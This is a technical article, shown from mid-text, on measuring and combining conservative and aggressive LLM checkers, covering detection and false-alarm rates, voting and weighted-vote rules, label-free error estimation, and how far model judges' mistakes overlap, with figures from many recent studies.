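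A fair comparison therefore means setting both checkers to the same false-alarm rate and seeing which one catches more errors. You can estimate this from the formula with one measured profile per checker. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a separation of 1.6, Sonnet 2.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 0.8. At Sonnet's false-alarm rate of 16.1%, Gemini would catch an estimated 72% of the errors and DeepSeek 43%, compared with Sonnet's 92%. By this estimate, Sonnet flags more readily than Gemini and is also better at the task, while DeepSeek's high detection rate comes from a low threshold.

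The estimate assumes bell curves, so it's better to move the cut-off and measure the result. If a checker gives a graded score, you can choose the cut-off that produces the false-alarm rate you want. Kim and colleagues tried this with each model's stated confidence. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cut-off with the best F1 raised the false-alarm rate to 34%, and the F1 they report implies a detection rate of about 71%. The formula would have predicted 81%, so it can overestimate detection. GPT-5.4 caught more errors (77%) with fewer false alarms (23%), which shows that it is the better checker of the two.

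This doesn't work for every model. DeepSeek-V3.2's median stated confidence was 95% whether it was right or wrong, so a confidence cut-off couldn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

Changing the prompt can also move the threshold. The researchers ran four models with differently worded prompts on 150 citations, 81 of them wrong. The table shows three of the wordings, with separations calculated from the two rates.

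| Checker | Prompt | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Original | 90.9% | 12.1% | 2.5 |
| | Shortened | 75.9% | 7.4% | 2.1 |
| | Encourages "uncertain" | 66.7% | 1.5% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | Original | 91.4% | 58.0% | 1.2 |
| | Shortened | 72.0% | 21.2% | 1.4 |
| | Encourages "uncertain" | 80.0% | 25.0% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Original | 46.9% | 13.0% | 1.0 |
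| | Shortened | 32.1% | 10.1% | 0.8 |
| | Encourages "uncertain" | 38.3% | 8.7% | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Original | 97.5% | 89.9% | 0.7 |
| | Shortened | 88.9% | 66.7% | 0.8 |
| | Encourages "uncertain" | 87.2% | 60.0% | 0.9 |

Changing the prompt's wording changed GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate by as much as 37 points but its separation by only about 0.3, which is roughly what we would expect if the prompt mostly moves the threshold. You can also compare models directly using rows with similar false-alarm rates. At around 8%, Sonnet caught 76% of the errors and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 38%. The sample is small (8.7% is 6 of 69 correct citations, with an interval of roughly 3% to 18%), but that does not explain a twofold difference in detection. The rates also leave out "uncertain" replies, which probably makes the prompt that encourages them look better than it is.

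Kim and colleagues tested whether a better prompt could help a cheap model match an expensive one. They had an automatic search rewrite the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, scoring each attempt on 200 labelled citations. On 831 separate citations, the new prompt lowered Haiku's false-alarm rate from 46.8% to 22.4% and its detection rate from 87.1% to 74.6%. Its separation rose slightly, from 1.2 to 1.4. Claude Opus 4.7, using the original prompt, caught 90.0% of the errors in the same set with a false-alarm rate of 20.5%. The new prompt made Haiku a more useful checker, but it still missed two and a half times as many errors as Opus at nearly the same false-alarm rate.

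### A small panel with opposite judges

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, tested judges on a different task, checking equations for optimisation problems. A language model reads a problem in words, such as how many vans to send on which trips, and turns it into equations for a solver. Each judge then decides whether the equations match the problem. The test had 132 faulty sets of equations and 60 correct ones.

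| Judge | Detection rate | False alarms | 95% interval for the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 32 of 60 (53.3%) | 40% to 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.2% | 1 of 60 (1.7%) | 0.04% to 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 91.7% | 12 of 60 (20.0%) | 11% to 32% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, vote of five | 93.2% | 7 of 60 (11.7%) | 5% to 23% |

The first two judges are the same size and are both derived from Qwen models, yet one flags more than half of the correct work and the other flags hardly any. Model family is therefore a poor predictor of how readily a checker flags.

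The conservative judge's ability is harder to estimate. With a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, its separation is about 2.0, close to the 2.2 of the much stronger DeepSeek-V4-flash, and it might only need a lower threshold. But the 1.7% comes from a single false alarm in 60 correct outputs. If the true rate is 8.9%, the separation is 1.2, not far above the aggressive judge's 1.0. The sample is large enough to show that the two judges differ greatly in how readily they flag, but too small to show whether they differ in ability.

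The false alarms are also worth reading. Most of DeepSeek-V4-flash's flagged the equations for allowing fractional quantities, which the reference solutions also allowed, so an instruction about whole numbers might remove many of them. Of the 132 items counted as faulty, 24 contained changes that either don't affect the best decision or add a redundant constraint. Excluding these, DeepSeek-V4-flash detected 97.2% of the faulty items.

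Li and Hai then ran the same judge on 5,769 sets of equations that Qwen2.5-7B had produced. It caught 96.5% of the wrong ones but also flagged 35.6% of those that gave the right numerical answer, compared with 20.0% in the smaller test. Some of those flags were probably correct, because faulty equations can reach the right number by accident. Still, the judge looked better on the small test's planted errors and hand-checked references than on real output. Its precision was 84% in the larger run, where about two thirds of the outputs were wrong. If only 2% had been wrong, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 5%.

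### Profiles change with the task

A checker can be strict on one kind of work and lenient on another. Peng and colleagues examined the mistakes three frontier judges made on agents' coding sessions and research reports. On coding, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Claude Opus 4.7 was more permissive and sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 often accepted partial reasoning, while Opus was strict about facts and formatting.

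Balanced accuracy doesn't show how readily a checker flags work. On research reports, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% and Opus 91.7%. A judge that catches 95% of failures and flags 12% of good work would score 91.5%, and so would one that catches 88% and flags 5%. Leaderboards that give only balanced accuracy are therefore little help in choosing a conservative or an aggressive checker.

Stricter prompts also affect judges differently. When Peng and colleagues told judges that each coding requirement had to be explicitly and completely satisfied, balanced accuracy rose by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and fell by 9.2 points for Kimi K2.6.

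The form of the checker matters as well. Gupta and Joshi's survey found that checkers that use a model to judge an answer mostly err by accepting wrong ones. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, found the opposite when models write a program to do the checking. They had 19 models write checking programs for 222 agent tasks and ran each program on valid and invalid solutions. The programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. (Not every missing acceptance is a false alarm, because some programs crashed or gave no verdict.)

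These averages don't describe a typical program, because 88% to 96% of the false alarms in the records that Yin and colleagues analysed came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. In one banking task, a program written by GPT-6 Astra rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted tools omitted a harmless lookup. Combining such a program with others, or adjusting a threshold, won't help. It's better to run every program on a known correct solution and discard any that reject it. One correct solution may not be enough, because some programs accepted the solution they were written for but rejected other valid ones, such as those that wrote a currency in a different format.

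Newer material can turn a conservative checker into an aggressive one, even within one task. When Kim and colleagues replaced papers from 2021–2023 with papers from 2024–2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash's false-alarm rate rose from 10.0% to 59.5% and GPT-5.1's from 41.1% to 75.9%. Most models flagged papers that were too recent for their training data. The rates for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 hardly changed, though these models may have seen some of the newer papers in training.

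Changing the subject had less predictable effects. On biomedical papers from 2021–2023, GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate was only 10.5%, but the rate for Qwen3-235B, which is much larger than the Qwen models above, rose from 53.3% to 97.4%.

A checker's profile can also change when you change nothing. Kim and colleagues sent the same citations and prompt to Claude Opus 4.7 in May and September 2026. Its detection rate rose from 75.2% to 90.6% and its false-alarm rate from 7.2% to 15.4%. At a 2% base rate, the precision of its flags would have fallen from 18% to 11%. Anyone who relies on a hosted model should therefore keep the labelled outputs and regularly rerun the model on them, adding recent ones.

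### Checkers with similar profiles tend to err together

Kim and colleagues measured how often each pair of 12 large models reached the same verdict, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement in the same way as Goel and colleagues' similarity score. They divided the models into those with false-alarm rates below 30% and those above. Kappa averaged 0.54 for pairs in the same group and 0.34 for pairs from different groups. They conclude that adding another checker from the same group adds little independent evidence.

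Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because two checkers that flag very different shares of the outputs cannot agree often. The lowest score, 0.15, was between DeepSeek-V3.2, which flagged about 82% of the citations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which flagged about 27%. With those shares, the score could not have exceeded about 0.16 even if DeepSeek had flagged everything that Gemini did. DeepSeek did flag nearly every citation that Gemini flagged, so the low score doesn't mean that the two models notice different problems.

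DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, both aggressive checkers, made more of the same mistakes than expected by chance. DeepSeek-V3.2 missed about 54 of the 606 wrong citations, and Qwen3-235B missed about 85. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 8 of the same citations, but they both missed 30. They also both flagged 244 of the 513 correct citations, compared with about 192 expected by chance.

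Pairing DeepSeek-V3.2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro would add hardly any detections to DeepSeek's own, but it could still help to sort DeepSeek's flags.

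## Combining the verdicts of conservative and aggressive checkers

Once you know each checker's detection and false-alarm rates, you need a rule to combine their verdicts into one decision. The simplest rules count flags. A panel of *n* checkers can flag an output if any checker flags it, all of them do, a majority do, or at least *k* do, for a chosen *k*. A weighted vote instead gives each verdict a score based on how informative it is, and flags the output if the total is high enough.

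### Counting flags

If the checkers err independently, the "any" rule misses an error only when every checker does, as before, and the "all" rule catches one only when every checker does. With detection rates *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ, the panel's detection rate is therefore

any: 1 − (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂)…(1 − *d*ₙ),

all: *d*₁*d*₂…*d*ₙ.

If every checker has the same detection rate *d*, the chance that at least *k* of them flag a wrong output is

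at least *k*: the sum, for *j* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *j*) *d*ʲ(1 − *d*)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* checkers out of *n*. If the rates differ, you add up the probabilities of every combination with *k* or more flags. The same formulas give the panel's false-alarm rate when you replace each *d* with the checker's false-alarm rate *f*.

For three checkers that each catch 70% of errors and flag 15% of correct outputs, the rules give:

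| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any of three | 97.3% | 38.6% |
| At least two of three | 78.4% | 6.1% |
| All three | 34.3% | 0.3% |

The majority rule improves both rates here because each checker is right more than half the time on wrong outputs and on correct ones. Otherwise, a majority vote can make them worse. Three independent conservative checkers that each catch 25% of errors catch only 15.6% by majority vote. If three independent aggressive checkers each flag more than half of the correct outputs, the majority flags even more of them.

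*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that a simple majority is the best rule for an odd number of independent voters who are equally accurate and better than chance. The proof doesn't cover a panel that mixes conservative and aggressive checkers, because their accuracy depends on whether the output is wrong or correct.

### One conservative and one aggressive checker

Suppose a conservative checker catches 50% of the errors and flags 5% of the correct outputs, while an aggressive one catches 90% and flags 45%. If their mistakes are independent, the "any" rule, which flags an output when either checker does, catches 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 95% of the errors and flags 1 − 0.95 × 0.55 = 47.75% of the correct outputs. The "all" rule, which flags an output only when both do, catches 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of the errors and flags 0.05 × 0.45 = 2.25% of the correct outputs.

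| Rule | Errors caught | Correct outputs flagged | Precision of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must flag | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| Conservative checker alone | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| Aggressive checker alone | 90 | 405 | 18% |
| Either may flag | 95 | 430 | 18% |

Each of these rules gives a single yes or no and discards the information about which checker flagged the output. Keeping that information sorts the outputs into four groups:

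| Verdicts | Wrong outputs | Correct outputs | Total | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 45 | 20.25 | 65.25 | 69% |
| Only the conservative checker flags | 5 | 24.75 | 29.75 | 17% |
| Only the aggressive checker flags | 45 | 384.75 | 429.75 | 10.5% |
| Neither flags | 5 | 470.25 | 475.25 | 1% |

When both checkers flag an output, it is probably wrong, and when neither does, it is almost certainly fine. Averaged over many batches of 1,000 outputs, the checkers disagree on about 460 per batch, and in 430 of these only the aggressive checker flags the output. Those outputs have a 10.5% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% before any checking, so the two verdicts nearly cancel out.

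So when the two cheap checkers disagree in the most common way, their verdicts don't settle whether the output is wrong. Rejecting all 430 of these outputs would discard 385 correct ones, while accepting them all would let through 45 of the 100 errors. Whether to send them to a better checker depends on what that costs.

Cases where only the conservative checker flags an output are rarer and more informative, because that checker seldom flags anything, but five out of six of these outputs are still correct. The figures also depend on the base rate of errors and on how independent the checkers are. If only 2% of the outputs were wrong, a flag from both checkers would mean a 29% chance of an error. If the checkers tend to miss the same errors, more wrong outputs will end up in the last row.

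### Giving each verdict a weight

Bayes' rule gives the same percentages without counting outputs. As with a single checker, a flag multiplies the odds of an error by *d* / *f*, and a pass multiplies them by (1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*). The logarithm of each ratio is that verdict's weight, and you can add the weights instead of multiplying the ratios.

| Verdict | Likelihood ratio | Weight (natural logarithm) |
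|---|---|---|
| Conservative checker flags | 0.50 / 0.05 = 10 | +2.30 |
| Conservative checker passes | 0.50 / 0.95 = 0.53 | −0.64 |
| Aggressive checker flags | 0.90 / 0.45 = 2 | +0.69 |
| Aggressive checker passes | 0.10 / 0.55 = 0.18 | −1.70 |

With a base rate of 10%, the starting odds are 1 to 9, whose logarithm is −2.20. If both checkers flag an output, the total is −2.20 + 2.30 + 0.69, or about 0.80, which means odds of 2.2 to 1, or a probability of 69%. If only the aggressive checker flags it, its +0.69 and the conservative checker's −0.64 nearly cancel, so the odds barely change.

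An ordinary vote ignores these differences in weight and counts every flag as one and every pass as zero.

To decide from the total, you need to know how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed error does harm *M* and a false alarm does harm *A*, it makes sense to flag an output when its chance of being wrong is above *A* / (*A* + *M*). That threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and the panel should then flag an output only when both checkers do. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 10%, and a flag from either checker is enough.

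That second decision is very fragile. If the base rate were 9% instead of 10%, outputs flagged only by the aggressive checker would have a 9.4% chance of being wrong, just below the threshold, so the number of flags per 1,000 outputs would fall from about 525 to about 90. A small error in the measured rates could have a similar effect. If the aggressive checker's false-alarm rate were 50% instead of 45%, an output that it flagged and the conservative checker passed would be slightly less likely to be wrong than the average output. A few hundred labelled outputs are often too few to tell these cases apart.

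These weights come from a 1982 result by Nitzan and Paroush. As *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) explains, they showed that the best way to combine independent voters is to weight each vote by log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the voter's chance of being right. That formula assumes that a voter is equally accurate on both kinds of item. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) gives the version for voters whose accuracy differs between the two, which amounts to adding up the weights in the table. However, its rule leaves out the base rate and chooses whichever label makes the verdicts more likely. For the worked pair, it would flag every output that either checker flagged, because even an aggressive flag with a conservative pass adds up to +0.05. When errors are rare, the calculation needs to include the base rate.

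*Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) works through a two-voter case in which each voter has a single accuracy. The more accurate voter always outvotes the other, so the weighted vote does no better than that voter alone. In the worked pair, however, combining the verdicts helps. The conservative checker alone makes 95 mistakes per 1,000 outputs (50 misses and 45 false alarms). Requiring the aggressive checker to agree with each flag cuts this to about 75, because a pass from the aggressive checker is strong evidence that the flag was a false alarm.

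### Estimating error rates without labels

Calculating the weights requires each checker's detection and false-alarm rates, which normally means labelling outputs by hand. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate observers' error rates from their verdicts alone. The method assumes that every output is either wrong or correct and that, within each group, the checkers err independently. It then looks for the base rate and error rates that best explain the verdicts.

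It starts by giving each output a provisional probability of being wrong, such as the share of checkers that flagged it. An output with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a wrong output and 0.2 of a correct one. Using these fractions, the method calculates

base rate = average probability over all outputs,

*d* = (sum of the probabilities of the outputs the checker flagged) / (sum of the probabilities of all outputs).

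The formula for the false-alarm rate is the same as for *d*, but with each probability replaced by one minus that probability. The next step uses the new rates as weights, as in the worked pair, and calculates a better probability for each output. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. A checker that often disagrees with the emerging consensus ends up with weights close to zero.

This can work because two independent checkers can agree more often than chance only if both respond to whether the output is wrong. The covariance of their flags, which measures the excess agreement, is

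*b*(1 − *b*)(*d*₁ − *f*₁)(*d*₂ − *f*₂),

where *b* is the base rate. With three or more checkers, comparing these values across pairs shows which checkers have the largest gaps between detection and false alarms. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, used this idea to rank classifiers and weight their votes. They found that the result can be a better starting point than a majority vote for estimating the rates in full.

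Two checkers aren't enough to estimate the base rate and each checker's two error rates. Their verdicts produce four patterns whose shares must add up to 100%, which gives three independent numbers for five unknowns. The four groups in the worked example could also come from a batch in which half the outputs are wrong, the conservative checker catches 17% of errors with 2% false alarms, and the aggressive one catches 73.8% with 25.2% false alarms. Those rates give exactly the same totals of 65.25, 29.75, 429.75 and 475.25, so you can't determine from the verdicts whether 10% or 50% of the outputs are wrong. Three checkers are just enough because they give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns.

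Even then, the data fit equally well if you swap the labels "wrong" and "correct". *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to yes-or-no verdicts from language models, chooses the labelling that agrees better with the majority vote. It then uses the method's uncertainty about each output to rank the verdicts by how likely they are to be mistaken.

A harder problem is that the method treats any agreement among the checkers as evidence of the truth. In HALLMARK, most models flagged citations of papers that were too recent for their training data. From those verdicts alone, the method could label recent papers as fake and give a high weight to the checkers that flag them most. *AGORA* (2026), which describes a newer way of combining judges' ratings without labels, warns that such methods inherit any bias that all the judges share. It also reports that Dawid and Skene's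 method needs several times as many items as its own to reach the same accuracy, even when both methods' assumptions hold.

The estimates also go out of date when the generator changes. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a judge's error rates can depend on the work it reads, so you generally can't carry them over from one agent to another. Checking the estimated rates against a small labelled sample is useful before you rely on them, and again after each change of generator.

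### How many flags to require in practice

Kim and colleagues also combined the verdicts of 12 large models on HALLMARK's main test set:

| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 12 flags | 99.5% | 88.1% |
| At least 7 of 12 flag | 77.9% | 19.1% |
| At least 11 of 12 flag | 49.5% | 4.7% |

Changing the number of flags required can make the panel anything from very aggressive to very conservative, but no setting justifies paying for 12 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone did better than the majority vote on both counts (91.6% and 16.1%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro alone nearly matched the strictest rule (47.6% and 5.0%).

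Giving every model an equal vote is part of the problem, since the likelihood ratios imply that a flag from Sonnet should get nearly seven times the weight of a flag from DeepSeek-V3.2. The independence formula also fails here. Based on the 12 models' separate false-alarm rates, it predicts that 99.6% of the correct citations would get at least one flag, but only 88.1% did. The models' false alarms must have fallen on the same citations more often than they would by chance.

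A majority vote works especially badly when every checker is lenient. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. All 14 then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

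A majority vote of the 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A "minority veto", which flags an item when at least four judges call it invalid, caught 30.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. The veto still missed more than two thirds of the errors, and at this base rate only about 36% of its flags were right.

Fourteen models also did little better than one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most conservative model on citations but the most aggressive judge in this test, where it caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback with a false-alarm rate of 16.2%. On the separation measure used earlier to compare checkers with different thresholds, the veto scores 1.2 and Gemini alone scores 1.1. None of the 14 judges flagged 26% of the invalid items, so no rule for combining their verdicts could have caught those. Flagging on a single vote would have caught at most 74% of the invalid items and flagged up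 to 42% of the valid ones.

The veto also requires labels, since the researchers used human judgments to choose four as the threshold. They used the same judgments to estimate the overall share of valid feedback by regression, correcting for each judge's leniency. With no human labels, the largest error in that estimate was 15.8 percentage points, worse than the majority vote's. With labels for feedback from five of the models, it fell to 1.2 points. The estimate helps measure how good a generator is, but it doesn't identify which outputs are wrong.

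Some researchers go further and reject a mathematical proof if any check finds an error. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied this rule with one model that checked a whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters. For GPT-5-mini on 1,000 graded competition proofs, detection rose from about 66% with a single check to 82%, while false alarms rose from 8% to 15%. A majority vote over repeated checks barely changed the results.

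When the researchers read a sample of 20 false alarms from GPT-5-mini, they found that 10 pointed to serious errors the human graders had missed, and only 4 were baseless. For the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were baseless. The "any" rule therefore suits checkers whose flags are usually well founded, and many cheap models don't meet that condition. Each extra run under this rule can add flags but never remove them, so false alarms can only increase, as *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) notes.

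*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares several rules with false alarms capped at 5%. The results are detection rates. In the first three columns, the open model gpt-oss-120b judges each proof 16 times.

| Proofs | Any of 16 flags | All 16 flag | Best number of flags | Separate check of each suspected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 0% | 19.7% | 38.4% | 70.4% |
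| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 1.8% | 33.3% | 69.2% | 84.7% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 0% | 29.8% | 35.9% | 58.0% |

The zeros mean that the "any" rule always raised too many false alarms to be allowed. It isn't always a bad rule, though, since it matched the best threshold at 82.9% with GPT-5-mini on Hard2Verify.

The last column shows a different way to combine an aggressive check with a conservative one. The model first splits the proof into parts and lists everything that might be wrong with each. Separate calls then judge whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The panel flags the proof if any suspected error gets enough votes. The second stage works well because judging one specific objection is easier than judging a whole proof. On the research problems, the method's AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.68 for judging whole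 proofs, and it also did better when both approaches used the same number of tokens.

This experiment used one model for both jobs, so it doesn't show what two different models would add. But it suggests that passing an aggressive checker's objections to a conservative checker works better than counting the aggressive checker's flags or getting separate verdicts from both on the whole output.

The thresholds in the table come from the same proofs used to measure detection, which makes the results look better than they would be in practice. In another test, Nie and colleagues set the thresholds using 100 other correct proofs from the Putnam competition. With ordinary voting, even requiring all 16 flags out of 16 was not strict enough to be reasonably sure of keeping false alarms below 5%, so it flagged nothing. Checking suspected errors separately still caught 45 of the 58 wrong proofs and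 flagged 2 of the 50 correct ones.

### Requiring every checker to agree

If an output is accepted only when every checker approves it, a single rejection is enough to flag it. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *VIVA LA VIDA*, used this rule in a system that searched for a proof of an open problem about error-correcting codes. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed every attempt presented as complete. Of the 12 attempts they reviewed, Gemini approved three that GPT-5.4 rejected. With Gemini as its only checker, the system would have announced a solution three times.

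The disagreement blocked all three, but this is weak evidence for using several models. GPT-5.4 alone would have blocked them too, and no expert has judged the three attempts, so it isn't certain they were wrong. Ten of the 12 attempts came from a run in which Gemini wrote the proofs, so Gemini may have been approving its own work. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether a second review by the same model would have had the same effect.

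The system also had a serious fault in how it combined the verdicts. In 10 of the 12 cases, Claude returned an error or a reply the program couldn't read, and the system recorded this as a rejection. Since all three models had to approve, the system couldn't have accepted even a correct proof in those cases. The logs looked the same as if the panel had unanimously rejected the proof.

If a checker fails for reasons unrelated to whether the output is correct, its missing verdict should not count as a flag. A weighted vote can easily do this by adding nothing to the total. In a simple count, the effect of a missing verdict depends on whether the rule counts "valid" or "invalid" votes. About 10% of the verdicts in Jain and colleagues' data were missing at first. Requiring ten "valid" votes out of 14 to accept feedback treated each missing verdict as a vote against it, whereas requiring four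 "invalid" votes to reject feedback did not. The second rule performed much better with verdicts missing.

Treating disagreement as a verdict can also backfire. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* on 2,035 scientific and medical claims. A checker had to decide whether a source text supported a claim, contradicted it or didn't contain enough evidence. They paired a small classifier, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with each of three language models. If the two agreed, the system gave their shared answer; otherwise, it answered "not enough evidence". The researchers expected this "conservative fusion" to prevent mistakes.

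| Language model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with fusion | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 80.8% | 74.8% | 11 | 133 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 75.4% | 29 | 145 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2% | 72.2% | 77 | 178 |

The classifier was right 37% of the time and disagreed with the language models on more than 60% of the claims. When they disagreed, the language model was right in 76% to 78% of cases and the classifier in 12% to 14%. Sensible weights would therefore have left most of the language models' answers unchanged. Instead, the rule let the weaker checker veto the language model's answer and turned each veto into a definite answer. Agreement was still useful, because answers shared by Qwen3 and the classifier were right 91.2% of the time. Marking the other cases as unsettled would have kept that benefit without replacing correct answers with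 wrong ones.

*MAVERICK* (Dong, Yao and Dong, 2026) describes a system in which three checkers use different evidence, thresholds and criteria to decide whether a reference is real. The system releases a reference automatically only if all three agree, and sends ambiguous cases to a person. In a test on 5,094 references, it gave a clear verdict on 93.4% and missed none of the 1,280 fabricated ones. The researchers claim that this avoids the usual trade-off between misses and false alarms, but it does so partly by leaving the remaining 6.6% for a person to review.

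The paper also argues that if each checker misses a share *p* of fabricated references, all three will miss only a share *p*³ of them, and that its results are consistent with a miss rate of at most 2.4 in 100,000. That figure depends on the three checkers missing references independently. The test supports a much weaker claim. If the true miss rate were *m*, the chance of no misses among 1,280 fabricated references would be (1 − *m*)¹²⁸⁰, which stays above 5% until *m* reaches about 0.23%. A system that missed one fabricated reference in 500 could have produced the same perfect score. Ruling out a miss rate above 2.4 in 100,000 by testing alone would require the system to catch every one of about 125,000 fabricated references.

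## Testing whether the checkers make the same mistakes

The figures for the conservative and aggressive pair assumed that their mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that the aggressive checker flags everything the conservative one flags, and more besides. Each checker keeps its own error profile (50% detection and 5% false alarms for the conservative one, 90% and 45% for the aggressive one), so measuring them separately would not reveal the problem. But their verdicts on 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, now look like this:

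| Verdicts | Wrong outputs | Correct outputs | Share that are wrong | Share if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 50 | 45 | 53% | 69% |
| Only the conservative checker flags | 0 | 0 | – | 17% |
| Only the aggressive checker flags | 40 | 360 | 10% | 10.5% |
| Neither flags | 10 | 495 | 2% | 1% |

Ten wrong outputs now pass both checkers instead of five. When both flag an output, it is wrong 53% of the time instead of 69%. That is no better than a flag from the conservative checker alone, because the panel is in effect one checker run at two thresholds, and the aggressive one flags everything the conservative one does.

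### How far two checkers' misses overlap

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an exact formula for the overlap. If two checkers miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the wrong outputs, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *r*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

The first term is the joint miss rate if the checkers' mistakes are independent, and the rest comes from shared errors. The worked pair misses 50% and 10%, so the joint miss rate is 0.05 + 0.15*r*. It can't exceed 0.10, because the aggressive checker misses only 10%, so *r* can't exceed 0.33. At that maximum, the conservative checker catches nothing the aggressive one misses, even though a correlation of 0.33 may look moderate. A clearer measure is the share of the better checker's misses that the other one catches, which is 50% if the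 pair's mistakes are independent and zero in the table above.

Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, whether fixed claims were true. With thresholds set to offset the models' tendency to say yes, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims on average. The expected figure would have been 9.3% if their errors were independent.

They also read the models' judgements from their internal activations, using simple classifiers called probes. With one kind of probe, choosing the two models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared misses fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another kind, shared misses rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The benefit is so small because much of the overlap in the formula comes from *m*₁*m*₂, so a checker that differs more but also misses more can leave the pair no better off.

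### How many votes a panel is worth

For a larger panel, you can summarise the overlap as a number of effective votes. If *n* votes each have variance *v* and their errors have an average correlation of *r*, the variance of their average is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. The average of *N* independent votes has variance *v* / *N*. The two are equal when

*N* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Nine judges count as nine independent votes if their correlation, *r*, is 0 and as one vote if *r* is 1. With *r* = 0.391, they count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would count as less than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

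The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main task was natural language inference, which means deciding how one sentence bears on another, such as whether the first supports or contradicts the second. Checking a summary against its source involves much the same judgement. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, and counted the majority label from 100 people as correct. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the models had to pick the better of two answers.

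| Test | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge | Majority vote predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best judge matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three tests. Kohli identified the best judge from the same items, which slightly inflates its score, but luck is unlikely to explain a lead of 6.5 points on SNLI. Some judges made the panel worse. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points, and six of the nine possible removals raised it.

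Unanimity was also weaker evidence of a correct label than it seemed. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% of such labels would have been wrong.

Ambiguous sentences in MNLI, where the models may share a reasonable reading that most people reject, don't seem to fully explain the shared mistakes. The panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and even less on RewardBench, where the labels don't depend on a poll. Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness of the replies barely changed the result. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average correlation to 0.456.

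Kohli tested whether difficult items explain the correlation by shuffling each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. The average correlation fell to 0.06. But human disagreement is only a rough guide to what models find hard, so the correlation that shuffling removed may partly come from items that are easy for people and hard for every model.

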